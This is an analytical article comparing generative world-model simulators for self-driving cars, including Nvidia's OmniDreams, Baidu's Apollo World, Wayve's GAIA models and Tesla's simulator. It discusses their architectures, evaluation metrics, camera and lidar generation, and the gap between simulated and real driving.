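To predict the next second of a drive, a video model has to learn a lot about where roads go and how traffic moves. Nvidia tested whether this knowledge would help the model drive. The team took a version of the single-camera model that had not yet been trained to use control images and trained it to plan a path.

The resulting policy receives video from the wide front camera and a telephoto camera, along with the car's movement over the previous 1.6 seconds. The main network processes these once, and a much smaller network then turns the result into 64 positions for the next 6.4 seconds. The policy is fairly fast because it doesn't generate video while driving.

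Nvidia compared the new policy with Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, on 574 scenes that the new policy had not trained on. Each run lasted 20 seconds, and both policies could replan ten times a second. OmniDreams can't accept new plans that often, so the images presumably came from NuRec. The new policy had a collision in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, although the new policy is smaller, with about 2 billion parameters to Alpamayo 1.5's roughly 10 billion. Nvidia calls the results "preliminary" in its technical report.

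The caution is justified. If each policy drove each scene once, the percentages amount to about 24 collisions for one policy and about 40 for the other. If the runs were also independent, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in twenty.

Most of the difference also comes from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Front collisions fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%, and side collisions from 0.6% to 0.4%. Nvidia doesn't say what controlled the traffic in this test. If the vehicles behind replayed their recorded movements, they would hit any car that drove more slowly than the original one, even where a real driver would have braked. In that case, the new policy may have scored better partly because it kept closer to the recorded speed.

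A policy can beat Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim without a video model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a free policy that does so with 68 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Nvidia's new policy, after less than a day of training on eight processors. Nvidia launched a 32-billion-parameter successor to Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 Super, together with OmniDreams, according to Pipeline's *NVIDIA Launches Alpamayo 2 Super Open Reasoning Model for Robotaxis*. The technical report doesn't compare the new policy with Alpamayo 2 Super.

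## Baidu's Apollo World, a published generator of camera and lidar data

Baidu's simulator, Apollo World, generates lidar data together with camera images and uses a learned model to move the other road users. OmniDreams generates no lidar, and its traffic usually follows a recording. Baidu is best known for its search engine, but like Waymo it also runs a robotaxi service. The service, Apollo Go, is the largest in China, and its fleet had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously by October 2026. Baidu launched Apollo World on 3 November and published a technical paper, *Apollo World*, the same month.

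The paper describes one way for a robotaxi company to generate camera and lidar data together, but it is not evidence of how Waymo does it. Waymo has said that its World Model generates both but has not explained how, and the paper cites only Waymo's public announcement of the model.

According to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), Baidu says the system can generate up to 100,000 kilometres (62,000 miles) of driving a day, about as much as one test car covers in three years. Waymo's fleet drives roughly nine times as far on real roads every day, and at Baidu's rate a billion simulated miles would take 44 years. A simulator of this capacity is useful for situations that engineers have chosen, but much less useful for simulating ordinary driving in the hope that something rare will happen.

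### Traffic agents that react

One half of Apollo World controls the traffic. Each simulated car, cyclist or pedestrian is an agent with a position, speed, size and goal. The goal is a place to reach and a direction to face there, with no arrival time, so a car crossing a junction can wait for a gap or change its path.

Agents move by choosing from a fixed list. Baidu's engineers cut the recorded movements of real road users into short segments and kept 2,048 of them for each category, such as vehicles or cyclists. Each segment is a small change of position and heading. At every step, one network considers all the agents together and estimates

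P(next states | recent states, goals, map and obstacles, the robotaxi's current action).

The robotaxi's action is one of the network's inputs, so the car behind can brake when the robotaxi does. The simulator then moves all the road users, and the network runs again from their new positions.

The network first learned to imitate recorded movement. It then practised continuing from positions it had produced itself, for the same reason that Nvidia trained OmniDreams on its own output. Finally, reinforcement learning deducted 10 points for hitting another road user or crossing a hard barrier, 2 for passing too close, and less for straying from the recorded path or driving too slowly. This stage cut the agents' collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, and their rate of collisions with the robotaxi from 0.32% to 0.07%. Their average distance from the recorded positions over four seconds rose slightly,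 from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

Baidu then ran Apollo Go's driving software through recorded scenes, both with the other road users repeating their recorded movements and with reactive agents in their place.

| Scenes | No collision, replayed traffic | No collision, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 92.32% | 98.94% |
| Recorded traffic conflicts | 0% | 93.68% |

Many of the collisions that disappeared were presumably false, caused by the replay itself. But agents that have learned to put avoiding collisions above almost everything else may also avoid crashes that real drivers would have had. For example, a simulated driver might stop in time where a distracted human would have hit the robotaxi. Baidu counts the removal of either kind of collision as a repair.

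The figures also suggest that the agents' reactions almost never caused a crash, whereas on real roads a driver who swerves to avoid one car sometimes hits another. In the ordinary scenes, reactive agents prevented 86.54% of the replay collisions, which by itself would have raised the collision-free share to 98.97%. The actual share was 98.94%, so new collisions could have occurred in only about 3 scenes in 10,000.

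In normal use the agents may crash even less, because the simulator checks each move before applying it. If the move would cause a collision, a simple planner looks for a safer one. Baidu switched this check off to measure the network on its own.

By default, the network gives each agent its most probable move, so unlikely moves, such as braking very late, are rare. Engineers can instead let it choose among several probable moves and favour cautious or aggressive ones. In a set of dense-traffic scenes, the rate of collisions with the robotaxi was 2.1% at the most cautious setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. This one setting can therefore change the simulated crash rate sevenfold, and Baidu doesn't report which setting is closest to real drivers' behaviour.

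A second network adds road users as the robotaxi travels. They can arrive from a side road or from behind a parked truck, but they shouldn't appear on road that the robotaxi has already seen to be empty. When this network added vehicles to existing traffic, 3.87% of the moving ones faced the wrong way for their lane, and 2.30% of the added vehicles, moving or not, overlapped another road user. Real vehicles sometimes face the wrong way for their lane too, for example while overtaking, but Baidu gives no figure for recorded traffic. If most of the wrong-way vehicles are mistakes, the driving software meets wrong-way drivers far more often than it would on the road. That might be useful in training, but it would distort estimates of the robotaxi's crash rate.

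### Ten cameras and four lidars in one network

The other half of Apollo World turns the positions into sensor data. Apollo Go's sensor set has six ordinary cameras, four fisheye cameras that cover the area close to the car, and four lidars that each cover 120 degrees. A single diffusion network generates data for all 14 sensors in the same pass, at ten frames per simulated second.

Like OmniDreams, the network follows control images that show the lanes and a box for each road user. Apollo World draws one control image for every sensor, and the ones for lidars are range images. If an engineer moves a truck, its box moves in the control image of every sensor that has the truck in view.

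Apollo World compresses lidar data with a network designed for camera video. Colour video has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Apollo World replaces these with distance, validity (whether the pulse came back) and intensity, which a small extra layer converts so that the network can compress them. Baidu trained a separate decoder on real range images to turn the compressed lidar back into distances.

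The network also has to work out which part of a camera image shows the same thing as a given part of a lidar scan. Baidu therefore gives every camera pixel and every lidar cell a sensing ray, which consists of the sensor's position and the direction in which that pixel or cell looks. Anything the sensor detects there lies at

point = sensor position + distance × direction.

Suppose a lidar is 2 metres above the road and a camera is 1 metre in front of it and half a metre lower. A point on the back of a truck is 19 metres ahead of the lidar, 3 metres to the left and 1 metre above the road. The lidar detects the point 9.0° to the left and 3.0° below the horizontal, and the camera records it 9.5° to the left and 1.6° below. The two lines of sight meet at that point. If the truck were farther away along the same lidar beam, the point would appear at a different camera pixel.

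The network uses the rays in attention, the weighted averaging that also connects the frames and cameras in OmniDreams. It adds a coded form of each patch's ray to the patch's content before calculating how well two patches match, so it can learn to take information from patches that show the same place. Sensors exchange information only if their views overlap, and only about the same moment, so the front lidar never gets information directly from the rear camera. The rays are measured from the car's position in the first frame, so they also encode how the car has moved.

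Baidu trained this half on 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, or about 460 hours, chosen for their variety of weather, light and traffic. The team followed Nvidia's staged recipe, starting with a slow model that removes noise in 35 steps and ending with a fast one that takes 4.

### Results on 200 unseen scenes

Baidu tested both models on 200 scenes kept out of training. Each model received the first real frame, a text description and the control images, and generated a ten-second clip. The team scored the lidar in four ways.

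The first is the Chamfer distance, the nearest-point measure that Wang and colleagues used for *Sensor2Sensor*. Baidu reports it in metres and counts only lidar returns between 3 and 70 metres from the sensor.

Return F1 measures whether the right beams come back:

F1 = 2 × correct returns / (2 × correct returns + false returns + missed returns)

A perfect F1 score is 1. If a model produced as many false returns as it missed real ones, an F1 of 0.947 would mean it missed about 5% of the real returns.

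The intensity score is the average amount the brightness values would have to change for the generated set to match the real one. It compares the sets as a whole within each distance range, so a bright return in the wrong place may not affect it. FUD is the point-cloud equivalent of FID and FVD.

| Measure | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance, metres (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.333 |
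| Return F1 (higher is better) | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Intensity difference (lower is better) | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| FUD (lower is better) | 66.74 | 56.96 |
| FVD, ordinary cameras (lower is better) | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| FVD, fisheye cameras (lower is better) | 48.7 | 43.4 |

The fast model takes about a ninth as many steps, with little loss of quality. Its lidar points are about 20% farther from the real ones, and its ordinary camera video is somewhat worse, but it scores better on three of the six measures.

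Baidu also compared its model with Nvidia's OmniDreams, but only on the front camera, because Nvidia has released only the single-camera version. Baidu trained that version further on its own data, then used Nvidia's method to make a fast model from it. The fast OmniDreams had an FVD of 61.45 and an FID of 13.53, against 43.24 and 9.47 for Baidu's fast model. So generating data for 14 sensors at once doesn't seem to have harmed the front view, and information from the other sensors may have helped. The comparison is weaker evidence of which simulator is better overall, because Baidu tuned both models on its own data and didn't compare their speed.

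### What the averages leave out

The generated distances can be off by more than the Chamfer distance of 0.333 metres. If the model puts a patch of road a metre too far ahead, each misplaced point is still close to some other part of the real road. *HelloWorld*, a September 2026 paper on another driving simulator, reports both measures for the same generated scans. The distances along the beams were off by 2.28 metres on average, but the Chamfer distance was only 1.07 metres. That paper adds the two directions together, so the figure is about half a metre each way.

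Averages over whole scans are even less informative about small or rare objects. Suppose that a scan has 100,000 points, that 100 of them belong to a dog, and that the model leaves the dog out. The nearest generated points to the real dog are on the road, perhaps half a metre away. The missing dog therefore adds

100 × 0.5 / 100,000 = 0.0005 metres

to the average distance from real points to generated ones, or half a millimetre. Return F1 might not change at all, because the beams that should have hit the dog would hit the road behind it and still come back. For a driving test, the missing dog could be the most important error in the scene.

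Baidu doesn't give scores for particular kinds of object or say how many of the 200 scenes contain anything rare. Its examples include a dog and a fallen traffic cone, but nothing as unfamiliar as an elephant. An elephant would also be harder to request, because text prompts in Apollo World describe the weather, the time of day and the surroundings, while the traffic half supplies individual road users as boxes. Baidu started from an existing video compressor, but it isn't clear whether the main network was also trained on general video, as Genie 3 was.

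### Asking for rain

A text prompt can change the lidar as well as the camera images. Baidu generated one scene four times from the same control images and initial noise, with prompts for daytime, heavy rain, a clear night and snow. In the rain, the road around the car returned fewer and weaker lidar pulses, as a wet road should. The truck ahead and the overhead signs stayed in the same places in all four runs.

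The ordinary cameras started from an image that already showed the requested weather, but the lidars had no starting scan. The weaker returns must have come from the text and from what the lidar part of the network took from the cameras. This is encouraging for scenes like Waymo's flooded cul-de-sac, but it's only one example, and Baidu didn't compare it with a real scan in the rain. The training scenes also covered varied weather, so the network had probably seen wet roads in lidar many times, but it may never have seen water deep enough to float furniture.

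The agents' network takes in the road users' movements and goals, the map, any obstacles and the robotaxi's action, but no information about the weather. Other drivers will therefore approach a snowy junction as if it were dry unless engineers choose a more cautious setting for them.

### Robotaxi software in the loop

Baidu connected Apollo World to the driving software that its robotaxis use on the road. The software receives the generated camera and lidar data and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, which a model of the car's dynamics turns into movement.

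The paper shows four dangerous encounters, in which the robotaxi brakes for a car that emerges into its path, a two-wheeler that does the same, a fallen cone that the car in front had hidden, and a dog crossing the road. The two-wheeler's rider backs up as the robotaxi approaches, and the rear lights of the car in front come on as it steers around the cone. Baidu chose these examples and reports no pass rates, so they show that the loop works, but not how often the software copes with such events or how often the simulator depicts them well.

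Apollo World can also simulate a whole trip, which Baidu calls a continuous virtual ride. The navigation system supplies a route, the driving software decides how to drive it, and nothing resets along the way. If the robotaxi hesitates and misses a gap at one junction, it meets different traffic at the next. Baidu wants to use such rides to prepare for new cities before its cars drive there. It shows four rides from a hotel at Hong Kong's airport to nearby destinations, and one stretch of road with light, medium and heavy traffic. Baidu doesn't say how long the rides were, how many it ran or how many reached their destination.

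Long drives are the hardest for a generator to simulate. Baidu's scores cover ten seconds, and in Nvidia's tests OmniDreams' FVD nearly tripled within twenty seconds. In districts where its cars have driven repeatedly, Baidu can build a 3D copy of the streets by Gaussian splatting and use the network to clean up views of it, much as Xiaomi's simulator does. In a camera-only test on damaged or edited scenes, the network reduced the FVD of the reconstructed views from 579.2 to 208.9 and raised their PSNR from 25.56 to 27.66 decibels.

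At the launch, Baidu also proposed criteria for judging world models (Sia, 2026, *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*). They include persistence, meaning that objects and details don't drift as the simulation continues, and a stable real-time speed. These criteria are sensible, but Baidu's paper has no measurements for either. The Express Tribune reports that Apollo World can produce camera and lidar data in real time, but the paper doesn't include generation times or the hardware the simulator needs.

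Baidu's team writes that it still lacks a reliable way to evaluate driving software in the simulator, one that distinguishes the software's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated agents. Without it, an engineer who sees a crash in a virtual ride has to judge whether the robotaxi drove badly or a simulated driver did something no real driver would.

The Express Tribune reports that Baidu already uses Apollo World to train its robotaxi fleet, while Sia reports that Baidu uses it for testing and validation. The paper demonstrates only tests, and its conclusion describes learning from simulated driving as something to explore.

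### Generating the lidar second

In Apollo World, the camera and lidar data influence each other while the network generates them. HelloWorld first generates seven camera views, and a second network then produces lidar data to match the finished images.

This lets a team that already has a good camera generator add lidar without retraining it. The second network can also work from real video if it comes from a similar set of cameras. But the lidar network can't correct the images. If the first network draws a van slightly too large, the second has to make the van too big or put it too close. The lidar network must also infer every distance from the pictures, whereas Apollo World's lidar has its own control images, drawn from boxes whose size and position are already fixed. That may be one reason for Apollo World's much lower Chamfer distance, though the figures aren't directly comparable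 because the two papers used different sensors, scenes and versions of the measure.

HelloWorld's team tested the lidar network on 100 recorded clips, and the generated scans had an average distance error of 2.28 metres. When the team only compressed and restored real scans, using a newer version of the compressor, the error was 0.40 metres, so most of the error in generated scans probably comes from inferring distance from images. In the area that three of the cameras covered, HelloWorld's error was 2.22 metres, compared with 6.17 for an earlier generator based on Nvidia's Cosmos, although the earlier model had only those three cameras to work from and treated each frame separately.

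The team also trained a correction network that slides each point along its beam to a more plausible distance. This raised the share of points that agreed with the next scan to within half a metre, after adjusting for the car's movement, from 67% to 83%. But the network uses neighbouring scans, including later ones, so it can't run in a closed loop, where the later scans don't exist yet.

All of these scores come from tests with real camera images. In a simulator the images are generated too, and the team warns that good results with real images don't guarantee equally good results with generated ones. The team shows two examples of lidar made from generated video, but there are no real scans to compare them with.

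*UniDriveDreamer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for generating camera and lidar data together, because a one-way flow of information makes the sensors less consistent with each other. Its model generates six camera views and one lidar jointly. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, its lidar matched the statistics of real scans more closely than that of an earlier system, UniScene (0.039 against 0.072, where lower is better). However, UniScene derives both kinds of data from a 3D map of occupied space rather than generating the camera views first. For Genesis, which does derive its lidar from camera features, the paper gives only video scores, an FVD of 16.95 against 11.44 for UniDriveDreamer.

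These scores also judge each sensor separately. A model could do well on all of them even if its lidar placed every truck two metres behind its position in the camera image. HelloWorld's team measured agreement between cameras by matching details in overlapping views and checking whether their positions were geometrically compatible. The average mismatch was 1.7 pixels in real video and 3.5 in video from the fast model. None of the three papers has an equivalent figure for cameras and lidar. Baidu illustrates agreement between sensors with one eight-second example, in which two overtaking cars keep their colour and shape from camera to camera and a truck appears in the matching place in the lidar. A simple way to measure camera-lidar agreement would be to run one detector on the generated images and another on the generated point clouds, and report how far apart they place the same vehicle.

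## Wayve's and Tesla's simulators, and how Waymo's compares

Wayve and Tesla simulate only cameras, but they depend on realistic images more than Waymo does. Both companies drive with an end-to-end system, a single neural network that takes in camera video and outputs steering and acceleration. Such a network has no input for a pedestrian's position, so engineers have to show it images of a pedestrian instead of skipping sensor simulation as Waymo did in Carcraft.

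Waymo uses a few large networks and a separate layer that checks their plans. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers that have gone further.

### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve is a London company that sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, bet on end-to-end driving, synthetic data and world models when he started the company in 2017, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

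Wayve's first GAIA model came out in 2023. According to The Decoder, it had nine billion parameters, and Wayve trained it on 4,700 hours of video from its own driving in London. Users could control it with text or the car's movements. Wayve (2023) recommended it for research, training and validation.

*GAIA-2* (2025), by Russell, Hu and colleagues, describes a model that generates several camera views at once of roads in the UK, the US and Germany. Engineers can set the car's movement, the other road users, the weather and the road layout. They can also supply an embedding, a list of numbers in which Wayve's driving model summarises a scene. This lets them request a scene similar to a real recording without describing it in words.

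GAIA-2 works on compressed frames, like Genie 2, and learns to remove noise by a relative of diffusion called flow matching. In the usual version, engineers mix a real compressed frame x with random noise ε:

x_τ = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · x

At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real frame. The network receives the mixture and learns to estimate x − ε, the direction from the noise to the frame. Suppose one number in the frame is 0.8 and the noise there is 0.2. The correct estimate is 0.6 at every step, so a generator that takes ten equal steps adds 0.06 each time and reaches 0.8. In practice the estimate changes from step to step, because the same noise could lead to many different frames.

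GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data, from several continents and types of vehicle. Wayve built it mainly for testing. Engineers can turn a recorded drive into a dangerous one, repeat it in different light and weather, or generate it as another vehicle's cameras would have recorded it. This last option is especially useful to a company with many customers, because the cameras on a van and on a low hatchback record the same junction from different heights.

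*Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, describes GAIA-3 as replaying real drives with the car on a different path and everything else in the scene kept consistent. This isolates the effect of the car's own choice. But if the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, the simulation is closed-loop only in that the camera views respond to what the car does.

Wayve says early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving. The only figure in James's report is a fivefold fall in the rejection rate for synthetic tests. The report doesn't give the rates themselves, so the fall could have been from 50% to 10%, or from 5% to 1%, which would save engineers much less work. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to check whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for safety evaluation.

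### Tesla's simulator

Tesla has described its simulator in talks and demonstrations. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, gave the most detail in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) and an update in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026).

Tesla trains the simulator on the same recordings as its driving network, but swaps what goes in and what comes out:

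driving network: camera images so far → next action
simulator: camera images so far + action → next camera images

The recordings include the car's steering and acceleration, so Tesla doesn't need to infer controls the way the first Genie did. In simulation, the two networks run in a closed loop.

Elluswamy says any kind of driving is good enough to train the simulator. The simulator only learns to predict what happens next, so a tailgater's recordings are good training data for it, but a driving network trained on them might start to tailgate.

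*ReSim* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, argues that earlier driving world models learned only from safe, expert driving and therefore predict safe outcomes when they shouldn't. If the driving software steers at a parked truck, for example, such a model might move the truck aside. The ReSim team added dangerous driving from another simulator to the training data. Tesla gets some examples of dangerous driving from its customers on real roads, whereas Waymo's cars have presumably recorded few reckless manoeuvres of their own. In one of Tesla's demonstrations, a person drives the simulated car onto a curb, and Elluswamy takes the result as a sign that the simulator generalises well.

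A single network generates eight camera views of 5 megapixels each, or 40 million pixels at each moment, more than 40 times as many as in a Genie 3 frame. Elluswamy showed a run of a minute or more at full quality. The same model runs close to real time with less computation per frame, and he showed a six-minute drive generated this way. At NeurIPS that December, Tesla (2025) invited visitors to drive in the simulator.

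Engineers use the simulator to rerun old failures. In one recording, Tesla's software passed too close to a pedestrian who was walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. In the simulator, a newer version gave the pedestrian more room. This is a sensible way to check that a fault hasn't returned. But if Tesla trained the newer version on that incident, the result is only weak evidence that it would give other pedestrians enough room.

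They can also make an ordinary drive harder. In one highway scene Elluswamy shows, a car on the right cuts in front of the Tesla while the rest of the scene stays the same. But on a real highway, the drivers behind might also brake or change lanes. He also suggests using the simulator for reinforcement learning, where the driving network could practise avoiding collisions over long drives.

Neither talk includes a measurement of realism. Elluswamy points out that even the wheel rims of passing cars stay consistent from camera to camera, but Tesla chose the clips, and outsiders can't tell how often the simulator fails.

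Since November 2026 Tesla has also generated the picture on the car's own screen. Reality View, a feature of version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software, shows the surroundings as realistic video, including from viewpoints outside the car. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, reports that the model has one billion parameters. In 凤凰网's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026), Elon Musk says it uses no game engine and only half of one accelerator in the car's computer. Reality View shows what is around the car now, while a simulator has the harder job of generating what would happen next.

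### Which simulators start from scratch

In its announcement, Waymo contrasts its model with most simulation models in the industry, which it says are "trained from scratch based on only the on-road data they collect". The first GAIA fits this description well. GAIA-3 probably does too, since Wayve mentions only driving data when describing its training and names no general video model as a starting point.

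Tesla trains its simulator on the same data as its driving network. Elluswamy says the simulator can also simulate Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, after training on some additional robot data. He doesn't say whether Tesla started from an existing model.

The description is wrong for OmniDreams, which Nvidia adapted from its general video model, Cosmos. OmniDreams came out four months after Waymo's announcement, but Nvidia had already adapted Cosmos to driving in 2025 with a set of models called Cosmos-Drive-Dreams. Baidu's Apollo World is a partial exception, because Baidu started from an existing video compressor but hasn't made clear where the main network came from.

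So "most" was a fair description in February 2026, at least of the carmakers and robotaxi companies that had said anything about their simulators. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the industry had until recently "relied entirely" on data from real cars and real situations, because engineers had been using hand-built virtual worlds, including Waymo's, for years.

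### Broad video or a very large fleet

Waymo is relying on a broad range of video to contain events that no fleet has encountered. The company says Genie 3's knowledge lets engineers explore situations "that were never directly observed by our fleet".

Tesla is relying on the size of its fleet, which Elluswamy says gives it access to "the Niagara Falls of data". He argues that rare events are very hard to stage, because the scene and the speed of every vehicle have to be right, while ordinary drivers encounter them by chance. He mentions 500 years of driving but doesn't say how long the fleet takes to produce it. The 1.3 million vehicles with Tesla's self-driving software would produce that much in three or four days if each drove for an hour a day.

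Tesla's fleet is more likely than Waymo's to have met many kinds of rare event. Waymo's 300 million miles give it a 26% chance of having met an event that happens once in a billion miles. Elluswamy put the total driven with Tesla's software at over 10 billion miles. Over that distance, such an event would happen 10 times on average, and the chance of never having met it is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. Tesla's fleet would probably have met every one of a thousand different events that rare.

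A person was at the wheel for almost all of those miles. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by the summer of 2026, about as far as Waymo drives in a day, according to Electrek. The lack of unsupervised miles matters for judging how well Tesla's software drives, but supervised miles are just as good for training a simulator.

Tesla also has to detect a rare event to keep it. It can't store all 500 years of video, so it selects clips automatically. Small networks detect particular kinds of situation, and other checks compare the driving network's predictions with what happened. A network that detects animals won't flag an overturned boat, and an odd event that ends uneventfully may not differ enough from the predictions for the other checks to flag it.

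Drivers also try to avoid some scenes, such as a flooded cul-de-sac or a tornado, so even an enormous fleet may have few recordings of them. But plenty of people film floods and tornadoes, so general video should help most with these scenes.

Fleet recordings contain more information about how people drive than other video, such as nature films. They show both what the driver did and how the surrounding traffic responded.

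However, training the driving network and the simulator on the same recordings can leave both with the same gaps. If the recordings contain no overturned boats, the driving network may fail to handle one, and the simulator is unlikely to generate one on its own, so simulated tests will probably miss the problem. Engineers can add cars that cut in, as Tesla does, but the recordings already include vehicles changing lanes.

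Elluswamy's best evidence that a network can go beyond its data comes from China, where he says Tesla's driving software worked even though the company hadn't trained it on any Chinese data. This is impressive, but simulating an unfamiliar street is harder than driving down one, because the simulator has to generate details the driving software can ignore, such as shopfronts.

Wayve also relies on driving data but emphasizes variety more. It trained its driving model on data from more than 70 countries, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. Wayve hasn't said how much of that data it used for GAIA-3.

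Waymo appears to use both general video and its own driving data, since it adapted Genie 3 to its own sensors. It is unclear how much general video still adds once a company has recordings from billions of miles of its own driving. To find out, engineers could hold back every driving recording that shows animals, train one simulator from scratch and another from a general video model, and compare the animals each generates with those in the held-back recordings. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published such a test.

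### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

Thirumalai, who oversees Waymo's driving software, argues that cameras "aren't enough" and that lidar and radar provide a backup and information that cameras lack. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards*, Elluswamy told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem rather than a sensor problem, and that cars should manage with cameras because people manage with eyes. The choice of sensors changes what a simulator has to reproduce accurately, regardless of which cars are safer.

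Tesla's simulator doesn't have to output distances, so it can be unclear whether a simulated elephant is close or just unusually large. The geometry still matters because Tesla's software estimates the size of objects from camera images, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes. If the elephant grows too slowly in the image as the car approaches, it will seem farther away than it should, and the car may brake too late.

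Besides matching lidar distances to the camera images, Waymo's simulator has to reproduce how much the same conditions impair each sensor. Suppose that in thick fog the cameras can detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, the lidar at 50 and the radar at 100. Such differences are the reason to use several sensors. If the simulated fog blurs the camera images but leaves the lidar clear to 150 metres, the car will pass a test that it might fail on a real foggy road. Waymo hasn't published a comparison of simulated and real lidar in fog.

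Training a simulator on general video would suit Tesla's sensors better than Waymo's. Internet video is already camera data, so a simulator for Tesla could use what it learned about elephants almost directly, while Waymo needs the extra step from video to lidar. But cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, which helped it build the fleet that makes general video seem less necessary.

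In slides, Wayve employee Simone Fabris describes the company's driving software as independent of any particular sensor or chip. But the published GAIA models generate only camera video, so if a customer's car also relied on lidar, Wayve would need a separate source of simulated lidar to test the whole system.

### The five simulators compared

| Simulator | Base model | Sensors generated | Interactivity | Published tests | Public availability |
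|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Genie 3, a general video model | Cameras and lidar | Closed loop; an efficient version runs in real time | None | None |
| Nvidia OmniDreams | Cosmos 2.5, a general video model | One or four cameras | Closed loop; the one-camera version runs in real time on one processor | Image quality, vehicle and lane detection, ranking of four driving policies in two simulators | Free code and one-camera model |
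| Baidu Apollo World | Existing video compressor; origin of main network unclear | Ten cameras and four lidars | Closed loop with reactive traffic | Camera and lidar quality, collision rates | Technical paper |
| Wayve GAIA-3 | No general model named; driving data | Several cameras | Reruns of recorded drives on a new path | Fivefold fall in rejected tests | Papers on earlier versions |
| Tesla's simulator | No general model named; same data as the driving network | Eight cameras | Closed loop; close to real time at reduced computation | None | Demonstration drives at a conference |

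Of these five simulators, only Waymo's is known to combine a general video model with lidar. The combination isn't entirely new in research, since HelloWorld compares its lidar with that of an older generator based on Cosmos. But Waymo also has a large driverless fleet that carries the sensors it simulates, so its engineers can check generated data against a huge number of real scans. Baidu has a comparable fleet and also generates lidar, which makes Apollo World the closest of the other four, regardless of whether its main network began as a general video model.

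The five simulators have much else in common. All of them can generate more than one camera view and respond to a change in the car's path, and all let engineers alter the scene. Waymo, Nvidia and Tesla all want to use simulation for reinforcement learning, and Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, a free tool for this. Simulation hasn't replaced road testing. Each new version of Baidu's driving software still goes through more than 700,000 kilometres of supervised driving on roads, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026).

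The project put Genie 3 to a demanding use outside games and demonstrations. Someone exploring a generated street for fun may not notice that a wall is half a metre out of place, but Waymo's engineers can measure the error against lidar and see whether it changes how the car drives. Waymo thanks 22 people at Google DeepMind, including Parker-Holder and Fruchter, for discussions and insights, so the Genie team had a chance to learn from the work. Neither company has said whether any of it improved Genie. Genie 4, which Gangwar reports is open only to selected testers, still has Genie 3's difficulty with interacting agents.

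## Experiments on whether generated driving matches real driving

Developers of driving simulators mostly publish scores for pictures and point clouds. What they need to know is whether software that drives well in the simulator will also drive well on the road. That depends on four things, which need different experiments:

- whether the scenes look real
- whether they obey physics
- whether driving software behaves in them as it would on the road
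- whether training on them improves driving on real roads

A generated scene can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A snowy street can look perfect while cars on it stop as if it were dry. A street with correct physics can still have snow that is slightly too bright, so that the driving software misses a lane marking it would have seen on a real street. Even if the software behaves exactly as it would on a real street, it may learn nothing from a scene it could already handle. Lower-quality video can also be good enough for some driving tasks. OmniDreams' video scored much worse with a lighter decoder, but a lane detector did almost as well on it.

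*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies of the simulation-to-reality gap. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or what software detected in it, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics such as acceleration, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of these four kinds of measurement, and three used all four. The paper also notes that better images may not change how the software drives, while a tiny timing error can cause a crash if the car would otherwise have barely stopped in time.

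A simulator gives engineers false confidence if the driving software passes in simulation but would fail on the road. It gives a false alarm if the software fails only in simulation. False confidence is the more serious error because it can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

### Physics in current video models

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight video models on objects that fall, bounce and collide. Each model received the first frame of a scene and a short description of the motion, and generated the rest of the video. Jain and Wu compared the results with a physics simulator's version of the same 100 scenes, and divided each model's position error by the distance between the moving objects' starting and final positions. The best model, Seedance 2.0 Fast, scored 1.98, so its typical error was about twice that distance. Google's Veo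 3.1 scored 2.47. These scores are a little harsh, because a believable bounce counts as an error if it differs from the simulator's.

Across the eight models, those whose frames looked most like the reference frames tended to have the largest errors in motion (correlation 0.89). This is probably because most of each frame is background, so a model can get a high image score by keeping the background still and hardly moving the object.

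Jain and Wu also trained one of the models, Wan 2.2, on 5,000 simulated videos. Its motion error fell by about 20%, while its image score hardly changed. Waymo's post-training may have improved Genie 3's physics in a similar way, and such an improvement could be hard to see in a short clip.

The newest models are better at some of these tasks, but *CRONOS* (2026) found that all the open-source models it tested had trouble reliably generating short clips of basic physical events. For falling objects, only two recent ones, Cosmos3-Super and MiniMax-H3, passed the benchmark's threshold for physical plausibility. Wan 2.2 had the steadiest background in that test but did not pass the threshold.

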